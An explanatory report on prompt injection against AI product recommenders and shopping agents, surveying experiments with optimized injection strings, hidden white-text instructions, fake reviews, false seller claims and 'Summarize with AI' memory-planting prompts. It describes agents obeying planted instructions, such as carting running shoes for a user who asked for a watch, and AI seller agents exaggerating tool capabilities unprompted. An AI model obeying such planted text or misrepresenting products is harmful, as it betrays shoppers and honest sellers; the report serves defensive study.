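# Prompt injection attacks on AI product recommenders and shopping agents

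## How text on a product page can steer an AI recommendation

A prompt injection attack on an AI product recommender is an instruction that someone writes into a product description, review or web page in the hope that an AI system will follow it. The instruction may be to favor one product (promotion) or to pass over a competitor's (demotion). Such attacks are possible because the AI is a large language model (LLM), which learned from huge amounts of text and produces an answer by continuing whatever text it receives. An LLM recommender reads information about several products and ranks them or names the best. A shopping agent also acts for the user, for example by browsing a store, filling a cart and paying.

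Many people already use AI recommenders, but few so far use shopping agents. In a survey reported in Fortune, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). A year earlier, it had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days. For now, a successful attack is therefore more likely to produce bad advice than a bad purchase by an agent.

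### From the request to the purchase

When a user types "find me an affordable coffee machine", the system first collects material. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT considers structured data such as prices and product descriptions, other third-party content, and the model's own response from before it looks at any search results. ChatGPT may also show summaries of reviews from public websites, and OpenAI does not verify those reviews. A slower feature, described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), reads retailers' product pages directly and gathers prices, availability, reviews, specifications and images. Amazon's assistant, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, draws on the store's catalog, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and the wider web.

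Sellers, reviewers and website owners write most of this material. Here, "product text" means any text about a product that one of them can write and the LLM may read.

Next, the software joins the product text to the user's request. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, set out a simple version. A template puts the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's query, then a heading for document 1 with the name of the first product, then the whole text of that product's page, then document 2, and so on. Leaving out two terms for randomness, they write the answer as

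R = M(T(Q, D, P)),

where Q is the query, D the set of pages, P the product names, T the template that strings them together and M the model. The attacker controls one page in D and adds some text to it. Everything else stays as it was. But the pages make up nearly all of what the model receives, and the query may be a single line near the top.

A shopping agent combines page text with the user's task repeatedly as it works. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the StakeBench benchmark, describes the agent as a loop. At each step, the agent chooses its next action based on a history containing the user's task, every page it has observed and every action it has taken. An agent looking for a coffee machine might run a search, open a few product pages with their reviews, and put one machine in the cart. A sentence from the second page is still in the history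 when the agent reaches the checkout.

AI shopping tools differ in whether they can complete a purchase. When OpenAI launched shopping research, users had to click through to the retailer to buy. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes how a shopper can set a price alert for a laptop, hear from an Echo speaker that the price has dropped, and ask Alexa to buy it.

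### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input never runs as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that LLMs have no such remedy. Inside the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or part of a word, and the model predicts each one from all the text so far, in the same way whether that text came from the user or from a coffee machine's product page. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should plan for the remaining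 risk.

Developers use role tags to show a model which text comes from the developer, which from the user and which from a tool such as a web search. Models are trained to follow the user and to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well this labeling works. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then relabeled real user messages as tool output, the label that an instruction in a product review would carry. Across four models, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, so the way the text sounded outweighed its tag.

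The same measure predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file instead of summarizing a web page as instructed. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the planted command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. Even without a change in style, stating that the following words came from the user made the model's internal representation of the command more like that of user text.

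*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash to buy a particular smart watch. One of the watch's reviews contained a fake message from the user demanding another product first. The agent looked up that product and noted that it was a pair of running shoes, not a watch, but still put the shoes in the cart.

Models can resist some planted instructions. When Ye and colleagues tried an ordinary fake user command on several OpenAI models, it succeeded in 0% to 2% of runs on all but the smallest, where it reached 26%. They attribute the resistance to training on familiar attacks rather than to an understanding of who is speaking. As reasonable support for this, adding forged reasoning in the style of the model's own raised success to between 56% and 70%. However, their probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and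 the attacks aimed to steal files, so their data can't establish how the largest current models represent a planted line in a product review.

### What counts as an injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the manipulative instruction, for instance to make a chatbot drop its rules. Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker places the instruction in material that the LLM reads during its task. The user is then a victim who asked an honest question, and the attacker doesn't have to interact with the system directly.

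The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested it on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, using a Microsoft Edge feature that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. They put their instructions in pages stored on their own computers. One demonstration, labelled "Prompts as SEO", made the chatbot deliver advertising without disclosing it. They did not measure success rates but remarked that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. Pfrommer and colleagues credit them with the first evidence, though anecdotal, of product promotion by injection. Systematic work followed in 2024 from Pfrommer's group and from Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr. The latter group had reported its results,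 published in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), to the affected companies by March 2024.

An example helps show the difference between ordinary selling and prompt injection. Suppose the maker of a coffee machine is choosing between three sentences for its description. The first gives the size of the water tank. The second claims that no machine at any price makes better coffee. The third tells any AI system reading the page to recommend only this machine.

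The tank size is a fact, and a model that uses it is working as intended. The boast is persuasive copy, meaning sales text, true or false, that argues for a product without instructing the LLM. A model that accepts the boast uncritically is still answering the user's question. The sentence addressed to the AI gives no reason to prefer the machine. It is the only injection of the three, because it is meant to replace the user's question with the seller's instruction.

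Persuasive copy can still influence what an agent recommends. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which varying prices, ratings, product order and short textual nudges caused large and predictable shifts in what LLM agents chose. Ye and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that an enthusiastic product page could make the model itself more enthusiastic, and so more inclined to recommend a purchase.

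Researchers also classify such text differently, which matters when comparing their results. *AgentLAB* (2026) applies the word "injections" to sales claims, such as a claim that athletes choose the premium version, which this report would class as persuasive copy. Nestaas and colleagues study a wider class, which they call Preference Manipulation Attacks, that includes misinformation containing no instructions. A success rate for "injections" may therefore include ordinary sales claims.

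Fake reviews count as persuasion as long as they only describe an experience nobody had. They usually target human shoppers, but an LLM that summarizes reviews will pass the false evidence along. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports a BBC investigation which found that misleading pages can influence the answers of Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots. False claims on a page are enough to do this, without any instructions to the model. A single review can also contain both false claims and instructions.

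Search optimization means making a page easier to find and use. In its rewritten rules for website owners, Microsoft accepts a version of this for AI answers, called "generative engine optimization", according to Search Engine Journal. It advises owners to state facts directly, use consistent names and put essential information near the top. The same rules include a full section on "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation". Under an earlier version, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, Microsoft could already demote offending sites or remove them from Bing's results. Google later clarified, on May 15, 2026, that its existing spam policies also apply to AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land. Those policies are broader, because they forbid attempts to manipulate AI responses whether or not the text contains an instruction to the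 AI.

### Who can write what, and what shoppers cannot see

A marketplace seller controls a product's title, description and pictures, and a seller with its own website also controls the page's code. Reviewers have less space, but they can write on other people's products, which makes reviews the natural place for text meant to make an agent less likely to recommend a product. In the shopping test in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a malicious reviewer tries to stop the agent from buying a certain product, and succeeds if the agent visits that product's page and then selects something else. Wang and colleagues likewise limit their attacker to reviews, ratings and the seller's own product information, and rule out access to the store's infrastructure, the agent's software or the developer's instructions. That restriction makes their results more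 relevant to real shops, because ordinary sellers and reviewers don't have such access.

Text on outside pages can also steer a recommendation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* reports that OpenAI thinks experiences shared on forums such as Reddit may deserve more trust than paid marketing or reviews on product pages. But anybody can open a forum account, and training the model to recognize genuine reviews has proved difficult. Images can influence agents too. In a StakeBench test that Rijo describes, changing only a product's image raised the share of runs in which agents selected it from 10% to 76.67%.

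Shoppers may never notice the planted text. White words on a white background are invisible in a browser, but many AI systems use a program that extracts the words from the page's code and ignores the styling, so they still receive the hidden text. Google's spam policies list the common ways to hide text: making it white on a white background, placing it behind an image, positioning it off the screen, or setting its font size or opacity to zero. Nestaas and colleagues used white text in font size 1 on a page for an invented camera.

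Where an attacker can hide instructions depends on the software that reads the page. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about garbage collection with six planted instructions, one of them visible. Four reached the model as ordinary page text. The program that extracted the page's text dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's alternative text, although comments had worked for Greshake and colleagues on Bing Chat in 2023. An agent that works from screenshots misses white-on-white text, but an attacker can write instructions into the image it processes.

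Saxton's system obeyed none of the four instructions. One told it to say that a £52 subscription was free, but it reported the price as £52 and listed the instructions as untrusted. The test covered one page and one home-built system, asked in three ways, and several of the instructions were blatant, such as those to run a command or email private files. An instruction to prefer one coffee machine may be harder to catch. Its effect is also harder to notice because, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, a person who sees only the final recommendation generally cannot know what the right ranking would have been.

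### The page has to be retrieved first

These attacks work only if the system picks up the attacker's text, and most studies assume that it does. Nestaas and colleagues state this as a core assumption. The pages they made for their invented cameras ranked too low to turn up in a general search, so the researchers told the search engines which website to search, and they concede that real shoppers are unlikely to do this. Pfrommer and colleagues also start from pages that the system has already selected. They offer preliminary evidence that adding an injection barely changes a page's embedding, the list of numbers a search system uses to judge whether a page fits a query. If this holds, a page should turn up about as often with an injection as without one, and an obscure seller's page may almost never turn up.

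The success rates in such studies therefore apply only when the system has read the page. If an injection works in 60% of those cases, and the system reads the page for one relevant request in twenty, the attacker steers 3% of relevant requests. Some search engines also pass the LLM only short excerpts of a page, and an instruction outside the excerpt has no effect. OpenAI says that its shopping research avoids low-quality and spammy sites, which should exclude some of the pages most likely to carry an attack.

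An attack through product page text assumes that the agent will open the page, and this assumption is easiest to meet with reviews. A hostile reviewer can post on a product that is already popular, such as a best-selling coffee machine, and an agent that opens the page gets the reviews with it. The attack still depends on the store showing the agent that particular review, out of what may be thousands.

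## Controlled experiments on rankings and purchases

To measure an attack's effect, researchers give a system the same shopping request with and without the attacker's text and compare the results. In the first experiments, they measured a product's position in a list of recommendations. In later ones, they gave the model a browser or a payment tool and recorded what it chose.

### Moving a product up the list

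In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) invented a catalog of ten coffee machines and asked Llama-2, an open model from 2023, to recommend an affordable one. Llama-2 almost never named the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. They then used an algorithm to choose a string of text and added it to that machine's entry.

The algorithm needs a number to improve. Kumar and Lakkaraju wrote down the opening they wanted, a numbered list with the target machine in first place, and measured how unlikely the model was to produce it. If s is the added string and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the desired opening, this number, called the loss, is

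L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | s) + log p(y₂ | s, y₁) + …],

where each probability also depends on the rest of the prompt. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to name the target first. The search starts with a row of placeholder tokens. At each step, it picks one position in the string, uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that should reduce the loss, and swaps one in. An attacker can calculate gradients only with access to the model's internal weights, which are public for Llama-2 but not for most commercial chatbots. The finished string looks mostly like gibberish. It gives no reason to buy the machine, and a person couldn't read it as an instruction, but it has the effect of one.

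Within 100 steps, the ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first. Kumar and Lakkaraju then ran the model 200 times with the finished string and 200 times without it, and the string put the machine first in most runs. However, they had kept the ten products in the same order. When they shuffled the catalog for each run, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in about 60%. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string tuned to one product order lowered its rank about as often as it raised it.

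Shuffling the products at every step of the search largely solved this problem for both machines. The shuffled tests are more relevant to real shops, since a seller rarely controls the order in which a recommender reads competing products.

Pfrommer and colleagues used real products and had a second LLM write the attacks. They chose 50 product categories, from personal care to garden equipment, and collected the manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each. To measure success, they scored each product by how early the answer named it. With n products, the first one named gets n points, the second n − 1, and so on, while a product the answer leaves out gets 0.

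Suppose a coffee machine averages 2 points out of 8, or seventh place. After an injection, it averages 7, or second place. It has gained 5 of a possible 6 points, so the attack has closed about 83% of the gap.

In each category, Pfrommer and colleagues promoted the product that the recommender had ranked lowest on average. The attacking LLM wrote several injections, received each one's score over two answers, and reasoned about how to improve them. The procedure kept the best injections, had the LLM write new versions of them, and stopped early if one averaged more than 7 points. The table gives the average results.

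| Recommender | Share of the possible gain | Average gain in ranking score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 96% | 6.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 5.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 76% | 4.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 3.38 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 54% | 2.89 |

The promoted products started near the bottom, so their gains in points are larger than a mid-ranked product could get. The result for GPT-4 Turbo is still surprising. Without an attack, it ranked products largely by their names, and the content of their pages had little effect, yet an injection in a page moved a product by five places on average. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like a user's instruction, wherever it appears. Later experiments on role tags by Ye and colleagues support that explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was also easier to manipulate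 than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model.

Pfrommer and colleagues also tested whether an attack works on a model that the attacker has not studied. They took the injections written for GPT-4 Turbo, repeated each one 15 times throughout the code of a product page, and hosted the pages on their own web server under random names. They then gave the links to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that can read websites. The injections still closed more than half of the gap, but the researchers again chose which pages the model read.

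### Agents that shop in a test store

All of those models are now outdated, and none of them made purchases. StakeBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, records an agent's actions in a working test store, from first search to checkout. It adapts each of 22 attack templates to 12 product categories, giving 264 cases. Two agent systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each ran on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the four combinations ran every case three times, for 3,168 runs in total.

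In 1,872 of those runs the attack was indirect, with the instruction placed in material such as a product review. The remaining runs let the attacker alter the user's own request, which a seller cannot normally do. The indirect attacks succeeded in the following shares of runs:

| Agent system | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.67% | 68.59% |
| BrowserUse | 52.99% | 53.85% |

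Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but by less than one point on BrowserUse. Testing the model alone therefore can't predict how safe a finished shopping agent will be. GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on about 91% of the runs they checked.

These rates combine several kinds of harm, including leaked addresses and canceled orders. Two of StakeBench's goals involve steering the agent's choice of product, one by inducing a purchase and the other through biased reviews. Both succeeded more often than the average attack and rarely disrupted the user's task.

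Wang and colleagues varied the product that the attacker wanted the agent to buy. When the product belonged to the category the user had asked for, the attack succeeded in 70.83% of runs on BrowserUse and 79.17% on NanoBrowser. When it belonged to another category, success fell to 30.56% and 27.78%, respectively. The earlier example, in which an agent put running shoes in the cart of a user who wanted a smart watch, was a cross-category attack.

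A likely reason for the difference is that a same-category attack doesn't conflict with the user's request. A user who asks for an affordable coffee machine leaves the choice of machine to the agent, so the agent can obey an injected instruction to buy a particular one and still do what the user asked. An instruction to buy shoes is harder to reconcile with that request.

For the same reason, the user may notice nothing. In the same-category runs, the agents disrupted the original task only 12.50% of the time on BrowserUse and 8.33% on NanoBrowser. A shopper who asks for a coffee machine still gets one, but the seller whose machine the agent would otherwise have picked loses a sale and probably never finds out why.

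Another test suggests that some attacks fail only because the agent never reaches the planted instruction. Induced-purchase attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs when BrowserUse started at the store's homepage and in 97.2% when it started at the instruction. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, because such agents will reach the instruction more often. This is true only if those agents also obey the instruction as readily as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

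The image test mentioned earlier was much smaller. Wang and colleagues added false promotional cues to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, which was offered beside packs of 8 and 12. The 15-pack's share of choices rose from 10% to 76.67%, while the share for the 12-pack, the original favorite, fell from 70% to 20%. Giving the 15-pack a low rating reduced its share to 23.33%, still more than double the original 10%. The false cues were persuasion rather than injection, but the test shows that a filter that reads only text would miss some manipulation.

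### Planted instructions and false claims

Several companies are building payment systems for shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures to record what the user asked for, what is in the cart and how the user will pay. The signatures prove that nobody has altered the purchase since signing, but not that the agent chose well, because the agent reads the product text and chooses before anyone signs the cart.

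Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten more, one description contained an instruction to rank that product first, and the agent did so every time. In six of these trials, the choice clearly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the instruction is less clear. The experiment covered only one request and one model, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

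Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on AP2's sample agent. One group of attacks planted instructions to change the cart, for example by promoting a product, demoting a competitor, raising a price or adding an extra item. These attacks succeeded in 56% of 50 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's default model.

Another group contained no instructions. The seller's text made a false claim about the products on offer, such as that the cheaper one was no longer available and a more expensive one had replaced it. This report calls such claims persuasive copy. A model that has learned to ignore planted commands may still pass the false claim on to the user as a reason to pay more, because the claim is not a command.

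The false claims led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to recommend the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the larger Pro models were no safer than some of the cheapest. GPT-5.5 accepted the claims in 41.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 instead declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third option.

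Louck and colleagues also tried to promote products with planted instructions and with false claims. Recent Claude Opus models followed a planted instruction in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models did so in 52.2% and 58.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (7.8%) but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32 (28.1%). The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that a model that resists planted instructions may still act on false claims. Two models largely resisted the false claims. Claude Opus 5 never acted on them in this set, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in 3.1% of scenarios.

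A larger experiment from November 2026 also concerns deception. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) tested nine AI models on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and reports that they bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. That average covers very different models, and only Claude Opus never bought the deal. The 37% measures how often the agents bought a deceptive offer and should not be read as a success rate for prompt injection.

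These results make it hard to generalize from the 2024 experiments. Some recent models nearly always resist both planted instructions and false claims, while none of the models Pfrommer and colleagues tested came close to resisting injections that reliably. Other recent models still accept most false claims, and paying for a more capable model from the same company may not help.

### What a test store leaves out

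Success rates depend on how much effort attackers put in. Louck and colleagues reworded their cart instructions over three rounds, and success on the same model rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. Pfrommer and colleagues kept their search small to save money, and point out that a large company could spend far more on a few pages. Wang and colleagues discarded many candidate templates after trial runs because they were unrealistic, repetitive or hard to score. A seller's first attempt might therefore succeed less often than the published rates suggest, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

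A real attacker has to get the text read, and the marketplace may also reject the listing or delete the review. In the ranking experiments, only one seller cheated at a time. If the makers of all ten coffee machines added an optimized string, they could not all rank first, and neither Kumar and Lakkaraju nor Pfrommer and colleagues measured what would happen.

No shoppers spent their own money in StakeBench's test store, so its results don't measure how often people would reject an agent's choice or return the product. Asking the user to approve the cart would catch some attacks, such as one that replaces a watch with a pair of shoes. But in the false-claim attacks on AP2, the cart contains a genuine product at its listed price, so the user can't tell from the cart that a false claim influenced the agent's choice.

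Commercial assistants may also have filters that a model tested on its own lacks. Louck and colleagues checked this with Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted their most effective false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials and recommended the cheaper product. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials with a page that lacked the sentence, so the sentence caused the change. These samples are too small to give a precise success rate.

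## Commercial services, live websites and what sellers gain

Other commercial services had changed their advice because of text on a web page before Google's assistant did. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which use an LLM to search the web and write up what it finds. They filled 50 pages on their own website with invented cameras, books and news stories, added injections to some of the pages, and asked the services for recommendations.

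### An invented camera against real brands

In the main test, Bing compared invented cameras with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Nestaas and colleagues measured the recommendation rate, the share of answers in which Bing recommended a given camera. An invented camera without an injection had a rate of 34.0%, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. With an injection of a few lines of text, its rate rose to 59.4%, about the same as that of the real cameras.

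Bing could recommend several cameras in one answer, so this gain didn't have to reduce recommendations of the real brands. Their reported rate is 57.9% both with and without the attack. Another test gives clearer evidence of harm to a rival. When Bing chose between two similar invented cameras and neither page had an injection, it always recommended both. After one page gained an injection, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. That camera was already in every answer before the attack, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the other one less often.

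Explicit instructions worked best on the search services, but greeting the AI by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Repeating the user's words also helped. The attacker's camera was the only product mentioned in 36% of answers when the injection used the same phrase as the request, compared with 0% to 9% when it did not.

Most of the queries told the services which website to search, but one test avoided this limitation. Nestaas and colleagues planted a footnote on their research group's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the group. They then asked for information about the group without mentioning GitHub. The attack succeeded in every run in which the model read the footnote: all 5 on Bing and all 23 with three models on Perplexity. However, the GitHub page was already among the top five search results for the group, and far fewer websites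 compete to describe one research group than to sell cameras.

Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers disclosed their results, so the 2024 rates don't describe Bing today.

### Attacks from somebody else's page

The attacker's text doesn't have to be on the page it promotes. Nestaas and colleagues invented a newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*, and used an unrelated page to tell the AI to cite only that newspaper. On Bing, this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks placed on the promoted page. This goal was also harder, since it required Bing to drop every other news source. When the attack only had to suppress a single story, it succeeded about as often as one placed on the promoted page.

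In 80% of the successful attacks, the answer never mentioned the page that contained the instruction. A seller could therefore plant the instruction on a page that nobody connects with its shop, then deny responsibility. That page might not need a high search rank. Bing was most likely to cite only the *Nachmittag Post* when it read the attacking page last, and in half of a set of searches on popular topics (news, people, films, recipes and stadiums), it read at least one page from outside the top ten results. Product searches may differ.

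Getting an AI system to read a page may still be difficult. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, collected 1,000 pages that had reached Google's top 50 results with old tricks, such as stuffing a page with keywords or building networks of sites that link to each other. They ran the same queries on nine AI search systems, which kept 99.78% of these pages out of their answers, mostly by never retrieving them. But 600 of the queries used terms connected with illegal content, which some assistants refuse to search for. A search for coffee machines wouldn't trigger those refusals, so the figure may overstate how well AI search keeps out cheating sellers of ordinary products.

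### When rivals attack too

Nestaas and colleagues argue that attacks can leave every seller worse off. They claim that an attacker takes recommendations from its rivals, so each rival does better by attacking than by staying honest. But once all of them attack, the AI recommends each product less often than when nobody attacked.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Suppose 100 shoppers ask an AI for a coffee machine, and companies A and B each make one. The numbers in this table are invented, and each cell gives A's sales, then B's.

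| Illustrative sales (A, B) | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | 40, 40 | 10, 60 |
| A attacks | 60, 10 | 25, 25 |

If seller B stays honest, seller A sells 60 machines by attacking and 40 by staying honest. If B attacks, A sells 25 by attacking and 10 by staying honest. A therefore sells more by attacking in either case, and so does B. Both attack, and each sells 25 machines instead of the 40 it would have sold if both had stayed honest. The remaining shoppers get a confused answer or none, and buy something else.

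To test the argument, Nestaas and colleagues had the services choose among four competing products and varied how many of the four pages contained an injection. Recommendation rates fell overall as attacks spread, as the argument predicts. Their graphs also print four positive or negative numbers for each model, but the captions don't define them. Each graph runs from zero attackers to four, which makes four steps. The numbers therefore most likely give the change in one seller's recommendation rate when it starts to attack, depending on how many rivals already do. On that reading, the changes in percentage points are:

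| Service and model | No rival attacks | One rival attacks | Two rivals attack | Three rivals attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Perplexity, Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

A seller with one attacking rival always gained by attacking too. But the last honest seller lost by attacking in all four cases, so attacking doesn't always help, contrary to what Nestaas and colleagues write. The largest drop was 99 percentage points, for Claude 3 Opus, which must have gone from recommending that seller almost every time to almost never. This fits the researchers' remark that the model often refused to recommend anything when it met several attacks.

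These results are therefore not a strict prisoner's dilemma. If sellers cared only about their recommendation rate and attacks were free, three attackers and one honest seller would be a stable outcome on Bing, since none of the four could gain by switching. However, sellers care about more than this rate. In the test with two cameras, the attacker's rate couldn't rise above 100%, but the attacker would probably have won sales because its rival dropped out of many answers. The zeros in the table may hide similar gains.

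Real sellers also compete for longer than one round. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers who decide in every period whether to attack, and who can punish an attack by attacking later. In the coffee machine example, suppose that B answers A's first attack by attacking forever. A gains 20 sales in the first period and then loses 15 in every later one. If A values a sale in the next period at δ times a sale now, staying honest pays when

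15δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 20,

which means that δ must be at least 0.57. A company that plans to sell coffee machines for years may meet this condition, but one that expects to close its shop next month probably won't.

Hu finds that sellers are more likely to stay honest when attacks are expensive and when they care about future profits. The model assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked. Real sellers see only signs such as rankings and traffic, so attackers are harder to punish and honesty is less stable.

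Hu also finds that making attacks less reliable can, under some conditions, make sellers more willing to try them. In the model, the market shrinks when both sellers' attacks succeed, because the AI's answers get worse and users lose trust. In periods when both sellers attack, both succeed 81% of the time if each attack works 90% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each works 50% of the time. Less reliable attacks are therefore less likely to shrink the market, and they may also cost less to develop. The result is theoretical, and nobody has tested it against real sellers' behavior.

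### What a sales sentence is worth

A seller can also influence an AI openly, with persuasive copy. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, estimates how much money one sales sentence is worth. The researchers showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added a sales sentence to one. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. They call the extra price at that point the sentence's price-equivalent.

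For example, one sentence claimed that a pair of headphones was the top seller, with over 100,000 customers. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the sentence's price-equivalent was 21.4%. This means GPT-4o would choose the headphones with the sentence at $121.40 about as often as the matching pair without it at $100.

Measuring only how often a model chooses the product with added text at equal prices would miss most of this effect. In six of the conditions tested, GPT-4o chose that product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price-equivalents of the text ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A warning that only a few items were left was worth 1.6%, or $1.60 on a $100 product. Relevance also mattered, as a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but 1.9% on a coffee machine.

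The values also depend on the model. The claim about 100,000 customers was worth 8.0% on Claude Sonnet. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with that claim even at more than twice the price, but largely because prices had little effect on its choices. Rewording the shopping request changed the price-equivalents of the strongest sentences by up to about 8 percentage points on GPT-4o. The audit also offered only two products at a time, so the $21.40 figure measures influence in a simple test and does not predict what a seller could charge.

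Rewriting a whole description can also help, but less predictably. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store called ACES, with eight products in each of eight categories. They had an AI rewrite the description of a single product to appeal to an AI shopper, and told it not to invent features. The product's average share of purchases rose by 2.69 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.83 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.64 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in 75% of the combinations of category and model, but some products gained a lot, such as a phone cover whose share rose by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues tried only one rewrite per product, and a seller that tested several might do better.

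Even the layout of a page can affect what AI search systems recommend. Chen and colleagues created 450 test sites that promoted different brands of the same type of product, and asked AI search systems to recommend products from them. Halving the average paragraph length was the most successful change on most systems. On GPT Researcher, an open-source system, sites with shorter paragraphs made up 59% of those in the final answers, although they were one ninth of the test sites. These queries, too, told the systems which website to search.

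Sellers may increasingly leave this work to AI, and the AI may exaggerate without being asked to. In Tang, Bai and colleagues' *Toolflation* (2026), AI seller agents wrote descriptions for real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. The researchers told the agents only to get their tools selected more often. Agents based on each of the five models tested began to advertise data that their tools usually failed to return. In seven of ten combinations of model and platform, the best tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share.

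When four of the models acted as sellers, AI buyers still chose tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the descriptions became so similar that buyers could no longer tell good tools from bad ones. Their success rate on the Amazon tasks fell from 89% to about 30%, almost the same as choosing at random. The experiment used data tools, not consumer goods, but it shows that competition through sales text alone can harm buyers, as competition through injections did in the test by Nestaas and colleagues.

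### What researchers have found on live websites

Businesses have already tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, not scammers, in industries including finance, health, legal services and recipes.

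The companies typically put these prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants store such information and use it in later conversations. If the assistant saves this instruction, it might favor the company weeks later, when the user asks for a recommendation and has forgotten the button.

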